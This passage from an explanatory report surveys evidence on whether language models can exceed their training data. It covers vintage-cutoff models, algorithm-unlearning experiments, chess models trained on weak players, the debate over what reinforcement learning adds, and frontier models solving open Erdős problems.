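Fine-tuning can introduce further leaks. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old reference works but then had Claude, a modern model made by Anthropic, rate talkie's replies. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists, like a modern web article. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges in future. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted a training reply only if all its words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the"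 and "this". Their model, TypewriterLM, followed instructions nearly as well as GPT-1900. On 376 requests that someone before 1913 could have answered, a modern judge preferred one version of TypewriterLM to GPT-1900 46.5% of the time.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Vintage models differ in size and in the amount and date of their training text, usually all at once. Luo and colleagues compared several of them with two modern models on standard tests. ARC-Easy has school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and guessing would score 25%. The researchers removed the scenes that depend on modern life, then had a language model rewrite some of the rest in the style of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth."

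| Model | Last year of text | Weights (billions) | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, modern prose | HellaSwag, old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-4B led talkie by 15 points when the test used modern prose, but by less than 2 points when it used old prose. The same change moved GPT-2 XL from just behind talkie to 11 points behind. Removing modern topics had made little difference to any of the models. Much of what looks like missing common sense in a vintage model may therefore be unfamiliarity with the wording of the test. Tests of such models on physics or programming have the same problem, because the questions are usually in modern English.

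The three vintage models get better as their cutoffs get later, but they also get bigger, and talkie was trained on far more text than TypewriterLM. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of a later cutoff. To do that, researchers would have to train models of the same size on equal amounts of text with different cutoffs.

Rankings also depend on whether the model has to choose an answer or write one, because a model can fit the language of a period very well and still be a poor source on it. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, includes both kinds of test. In the tests that compared the probabilities models gave to ready-made answers, talkie's base model came first in every category. Some modern models scored below chance because they gave authentic old answers lower probabilities than answers in modern style. When the models wrote their own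 answers, talkie got about a fifth of the knowledge questions right, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model, got 98%.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

Current vintage models struggle with two-line functions, so they are hardly capable enough for a serious test of rediscovery. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead started with capable modern models and used unlearning to suppress one idea at a time. Training a new model without each idea would have been cleaner, but they considered it far too expensive.

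The researchers chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. They used Gemma-4-12B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. Gemma and one of the Qwen versions write out long reasoning before they answer. For each algorithm, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to stop revealing it. The copy answered questions about the algorithm, and another model rewarded replies that were readable but disclosed nothing. Hardly any replies earned a reward at first, so the researchers added an initial round of fine-tuning on replies that resembled refusals.

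The copy then had to solve a programming problem that needed the missing algorithm. It could run code. When a solution failed, the same model, in a second role, commented on what had gone wrong, and the copy could try again. A solution counted only if it passed every test within a time limit, which ruled out slow methods that people already knew. Each copy had 128 attempts at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words. The table gives the average success rate, with the number of algorithms solved at least once in brackets.

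| Model after unlearning | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without long reasoning | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B with long reasoning | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B with long reasoning | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Before unlearning, the two models that reason at length solved nearly all of the problems. After unlearning, all three models failed every attempt at 9 of the 20 algorithms when given no hints. By the rule for repeated failures, 128 failures in a row put the success rate below about 2.3%, so some of a thousand more attempts might succeed.

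Difficulty explains most of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues took difficulty ratings from a Chinese programming site. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms at the easier levels, and none recovered any of the 6 at the harder ones. (The other two algorithms, which also defeated every model, do not fall into either group.)

The exception among the easy algorithms finds the item that makes up more than half of a long list, using a single pass and almost no memory. It stores one candidate and a counter. It adds one to the counter when the next item matches the candidate and subtracts one when it does not, and whenever the counter reaches zero, it takes the next item as its new candidate. Each subtraction cancels one item against a different one, so an item with a majority cannot be cancelled out completely. The method fits in a few lines, but no model found it without help, and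 none succeeded more than 5.5% of the time with a general hint. When given the steps, the Qwen model that reasons at length succeeded every time.

A shortage of evidence cannot explain a failure like that, because the model still contained everything needed to derive the method, just as it still contained the premises for the deleted theorem. Solomonoff's ideal learner would favour such a short program, but it has unlimited time to run through all the others. A real model has to search, and it may have trouble finding a solution even when that solution is short.

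The two kinds of hint help distinguish finding an idea from carrying it out. A step-by-step hint states the algorithm in plain language, so success with it shows that the model can turn a description into code. Results with the general hints are better evidence about invention. Each model solved three more algorithms with these hints than without them, which suggests that it sometimes needed only a general direction.

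### Why the recovery rates are probably too generous

Unlearning tends to suppress knowledge without removing it, as the medical models demonstrated. A copy that succeeds may therefore have remembered the algorithm and not reinvented it. Let $a$ be the chance that a model invents the algorithm when it has no memory of it, and $r$ the chance that some memory survives and gives the answer. The observed success rate is

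$$r+(1-r)\,a$$

If $a$ is 10% and $r$ is 25%, the model succeeds 32.5% of the time, more than three times its real rate of invention.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether each copy still remembered its algorithm by asking about it and measuring the share of answers that revealed nothing. That share averaged 96% for the Qwen model that reasons at length, 94% for the other Qwen model and 90% for Gemma, but was only 72% to 82% for Dijkstra's algorithm. A quarter of Gemma's answers about Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed something, so its 88% success rate in recovering that algorithm may partly reflect memory. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model had forgotten an algorithm, because it can learn to avoid describing the algorithm while keeping the ability to write it.

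For this reason, Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an upper bound on the ability to invent, though only an approximate one, because unlearning can also lower the rate. Before unlearning, Gemma scored 82% on mathematics competition problems. The copy that had unlearned a method for reversing a text-compression step scored 46%, and the copy that had unlearned an algorithm for assigning workers to jobs scored 53%. Neither copy recovered its algorithm without hints, perhaps partly because unlearning had damaged its general reasoning.

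The researchers respond that the copies kept their programming skill, because step-by-step hints brought success rates back up. This result gives their claim some support, but following instructions takes less reasoning than inventing a method. The researchers also kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to avoid teaching the models to refuse them. The nine failures are still fairly good evidence, though not proof, that these models rarely reinvent hard algorithms. The successes are weaker evidence than the failures.

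In a second experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged but blocked models from writing certain tokens in the algorithm's name while the models worked on a problem. Across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion weights, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Apparently these models often solve a problem by first recalling the solution's name. Blocking tokens may also disrupt their reasoning in other ways, though their scores on broader reasoning tests stayed high.

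More feedback raised the models' success rates but not the number of algorithms they could find. For the Qwen model that reasons at length, the success rate was 20.5% without comments on failed solutions, 30.1% with comments from the model itself and 36.6% with comments from a much stronger model. It found half of the algorithms in all three cases. Without comments, it tended to write less after each failure and then give up.

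### What models of this size can say about larger ones

Models with 4 to 12 billion weights are small by current standards, and results already vary widely among them. The two Qwen models are the same size and differ mainly in how they reason, yet one recovered algorithms more than four times as often as the other. If better reasoning changes this ability so much, it could change again in far larger systems that reason for far longer. Zhao and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to larger models. They also acknowledge that systems built on language models have found algorithms better than any human design for certain tasks. The next section discusses such results.

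Larger vintage models would allow a cleaner test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. *Time Machine Experiments*, from September, still counts the 13-billion-weight talkie among the largest of its kind. The supply of old text may limit how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less text, and no one would have expected even the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity. A stronger model would need to practice reasoning on other material, such as mathematical problems generated by a program, and its developers would have to make sure that this material did not contain the physics they were testing for.

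## Models that outperform the examples they learned from

A model can do better than the examples it learned from when the people who produced them make different mistakes, and it can do much better when it also learns from its own attempts. If it could only copy its examples, a cap on their quality would also cap the model, and training on weak chess games would produce a weak chess player.

### Chess models trained on weak players

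In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three Transformers to predict the next move in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. A rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and higher is better. The training data included each game's moves and outcome, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

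Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At a temperature of 0.001, which leaves almost no randomness, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500. The model capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap.

### Scattered mistakes and shared mistakes

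To apply a temperature $\tau$, one divides the network's scores by $\tau$ before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$P_\tau(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$ at a temperature of 1. Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time, and that the model has learned these proportions. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the best move now has a probability of

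$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+6\times 0.1^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.22}\approx 0.73$$

In another position, 40% of players again find the best move, but the other 60% all fall into the same trap. Lowering the temperature then makes the model play worse.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered mistakes | Chance of the best move, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
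| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature therefore works like a vote among the players in the data, in which the most popular move wins whether or not it is the best.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a model cannot beat its best teacher without such a vote. They assume that $k$ players all face the same positions equally often. A perfect predictor then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities, $\bar f$, so its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

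$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The votes can all come from one expert. If that expert usually plays the best move but sometimes picks one at random, a low temperature provably lets a model outperform them.

In the real games, the average gain per move was modest. For the model capped at 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. Avoiding a blunder in a few critical positions can decide a game, which is probably why small average gains add up to several hundred rating points.

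After about the fifteenth move of a chess game, nearly every position is new, so the training data don't show what players did in it. The model has to predict what they would do from what players did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal activity distinguished positions by which side was winning, so it had some basis for judging similarity.

### Why the effect stopped at 1,500

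Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 can be treated as a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1,500 can't be treated as a player rated 2,000 who does the same. The 1,500-rated player's remaining mistakes would then come from things that most players at that level do not understand, so a vote cannot correct them.

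To test this, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions. The spread was widest in the data capped at 1,000 and narrowest in the data capped at 1,500, as their explanation requires. But players can agree because they all find the best move or because they all make the same mistake, and this measure can't distinguish between these cases. It also leaves out most of the middle game, because positions there rarely repeat.

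A simpler explanation may be that something about the models themselves held all three near 1,500. They had only 50 million weights and played without seeing the board, and two of them ended up there despite very different training data. Training a larger model on the games capped at 1,500 would help decide between the explanations.

The chess result is narrow because the training data contained many of the individual good moves, and the model only played them more consistently. Zhang and colleagues state that this kind of error removal is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

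### Three ways to exceed the data

In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can do better than everyone it learned from. They tested each by fine-tuning small language models on paragraphs of invented facts from simulated experts who each knew only some of them.

The first, denoising, is the effect seen in chess. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made random errors on the rest, the model trained on their answers got over 80% of questions right. On each question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

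The second, selection, depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 50%. If each of them writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that simply reproduces the proportions in the text scores 90%, without any change of temperature. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both in this way only if

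$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\bigr]>0$$

where $r$ is an expert's score on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. In words, the better-informed expert has to write more. In the experiments, the model became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. A filter that removed specialists' writing on a subject but kept everyone else's would reverse this condition.

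In the third case, generalisation, no expert knows the answer. One expert might know where a person was born, and another might know who governs that place, but no expert knows who governs the person's birthplace. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of such questions correctly after training on 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert did know. Guessing based on which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%.

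Only the third case goes beyond the answers in the data, and it was by far the hardest. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, where a model develops an ability that does not come from combining what its sources know.

### Whether predicting text takes more skill than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also argues against a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), on the grounds that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. Somebody who writes "3,233 = 53 × 61" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A model that has read only "3,233 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. If it can't, and spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 candidates for the first factor, its loss on that factor is ten bits. A model that can factor the number has a loss close to zero, so training favours the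 ability to factor even if none of the writers had it.

Yudkowsky gives other examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may have been unable to predict. A writer may spend days revising an essay, but a model has to predict each word in a fixed number of computational steps. Even predicting a human error takes skill, because the predictor has to know which error this writer will make, and an actor can reproduce someone's mistakes perfectly without being prone to them.

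Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One argues that the two have no common scale, since human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Others point out that a task can reward an ability that no realistic network will acquire from it. For example, no model will learn to factor the huge numbers used in cryptography just because some web page lists their factors. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering only the claim that a system trained to imitate people cannot become more capable than they are. His argument refutes that claim, but it gives no reason to expect any particular ability from a particular model.

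A more serious reply is that training rewards better prediction, but a better predictor would not necessarily write better answers. Suppose a model has worked out a proof of a famous open conjecture. If a prompt begins "Here is a proof of", followed by the conjecture's name, the model should still predict a flawed attempt by an amateur, because that is what usually follows those words. Dating the prompt to 2050 does not help much, since a document on today's internet with that date is probably fiction. To elicit the proof, the prompt might need to include so much detail about it that the prompt's writer would have nearly found it already. A model fine-tuned to answer questions predicts what an assistant would plausibly write, which may not be the best answer the model could infer.

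The same reply questions how much a model could infer, since several explanations may fit the text equally well and a model cannot run experiments during pretraining to choose between them.

At a temperature of 1, a chess model that better predicts weak players also reproduces their blunders more accurately. At a low temperature, it picks the move most players would choose, but it is still predicting what players would do rather than assessing which move is best. So even if predicting text gives a model abilities that the text's writers lacked, developers need some other method to make the model use them.

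### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning can train a model to outperform the examples it learned from, because it rewards answers for being right rather than for being likely. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as putting data generation and training into a single loop. The training data then include the model's own attempts and are no longer a fixed collection of human text.

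One common version of the method also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting probabilities. Every correct answer gains by the same factor, whether or not it was popular. In the position where 60% of players fall into a trap, a factor of 10 raises the best move from 40% to 87%, whereas lowering the temperature made it rarer. A reward can therefore correct a mistake that most of the training data share.

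But the formula multiplies probabilities the model already has. A factor of 10 turns a chance of one in a billion into one in 100 million. The practical problem is worse, because the model learns only from the attempts it makes. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight attempts at a problem, the chance that any of them succeeds is 0.8%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* gives this as the theoretical reason to expect a limit, because without a correct sample there is no reward to learn from.

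Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems. Once the model has learned those, it may succeed at harder ones often enough to learn from them too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this ordering can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, so the difficulty rises as it improves. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, starting with only the rules. Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed earlier champion programs. AlphaZero used no human games, so a cap on their quality would have made no difference to it.

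Chess is an unusually favourable case because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming are almost as favourable, since software can check a formal proof or run a test. Most essays and business plans can't be checked this way, so training can reward only what a fallible judge prefers. A model trained on its own output can then learn the judge's mistakes instead of the original authors'.

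### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, start reinforcement learning after pretraining on a vast amount of human text. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches them anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after this training. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

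The retrained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

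Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but makes it stop trying the approach that works on B, so its success rate on B falls to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the retrained model solves only A.

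Yue and colleagues conclude that the retrained models draw on reasoning the original could already produce. To check this, they measured how likely the original model was to produce the retrained model's solutions, using only two problems. Those solutions were at least as likely as the original's own typical ones. They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model did better than the original at every number of attempts they compared. On this account, a model gains new abilities from outside examples but not from its own.

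A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and for 5 of 6 from a harder competition. The researchers limit their conclusion to current methods and say that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change the result.

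*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* takes the other side. It argues that reinforcement learning improves the separate steps of a task, and that this makes chains of steps possible which the original model never completed. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and training raises the success rate on each from 60% to 95%. The chance of completing the whole task goes from

$$0.6^{30}\approx 2\times10^{-7}\quad\text{to}\quad 0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$$

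The original model would almost certainly fail all of 1,000 attempts, while the retrained one would succeed about once in five. On a 10-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.6% to 60%. Even at 0.6%, the original model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about when to call an ability rare and when to call it missing. For short problems, it is accurate enough to say that an ability has become more frequent, but for long tasks, making each step more reliable can have the same practical effect as adding a new ability, even if the original model could already do every step.

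Newer results have not ended the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on a 14-billion-weight model in which the single-attempt success rate rose by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It presents this as support for Yue's view. However, those shares equal 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem. These experiments also used small models, and nobody has published a similar comparison for a frontier model, whose developers spend far more on reinforcement learning.

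### Frontier models and open problems

If a model solves a problem that no human has solved, its training data cannot have contained the full solution, at least not in published form. Many recent attempts to solve such problems with models have focused on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website.

An existing solution can easily be mistaken for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the model had found an existing solution in the literature. The same article describes a more convincing case from January 2026. It also includes warnings from the mathematician Terence Tao that many Erdős problems had attracted little serious effort and that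 people seldom report failed attempts.

By spring, models were producing work that mathematicians found more interesting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes Tao as saying one solution revealed a previously undescribed link between two areas of mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

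To measure such abilities under fixed conditions, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the problems still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting test of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

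OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to 5, at a cost of over $220,000. These scores may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof about points in the plane took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

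One of the five is a question that Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra disproved this by constructing, for any fixed fraction, a set whose largest number is below that fraction of $2^n$.

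Astra probably did not retrieve these solutions from memory. No one had published a solution to any of the 68 problems by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that every model it had tested by late October had a knowledge cutoff of June or earlier. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also found what seemed to be three distinct arguments among Astra's six solutions to one problem, and three among its four solutions to another. A model that had memorised a single proof would be unlikely to produce several different arguments.

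By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that nearly all of its results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. If so, human guidance cannot account for most of those results.

### What undisclosed training data leave open

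These results rule out the simplest view of a model, that it is a store of finished answers. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of restricting data, because nobody withheld anything from these models in a controlled way. An open problem has no published solution, but the literature may contain every technique the solution needs. In this respect it resembles the deleted theorem discussed earlier, whose premises all remain. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones.

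OpenAI has not disclosed what Astra learned from. Its training may have included partial results on the same problems, solutions that the company paid mathematicians to write, or proofs generated by other models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of its ability came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, or whether removing some of the data, such as every paper on graph theory, would have prevented a particular proof. By contrast, in the experiments on small models that had to reinvent known algorithms, researchers knew which idea they were trying to suppress, but the models were not very capable.

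The frontier results also don't test whether the quality of the training data limits the quality of a model's output, because Astra presumably trained on the best mathematics people have written, whereas the chess models trained only on games by weak players. A comparable experiment would train a large model on mathematics no better than an average undergraduate's, train it further with feedback from a proof checker, and measure how good its mathematics became.
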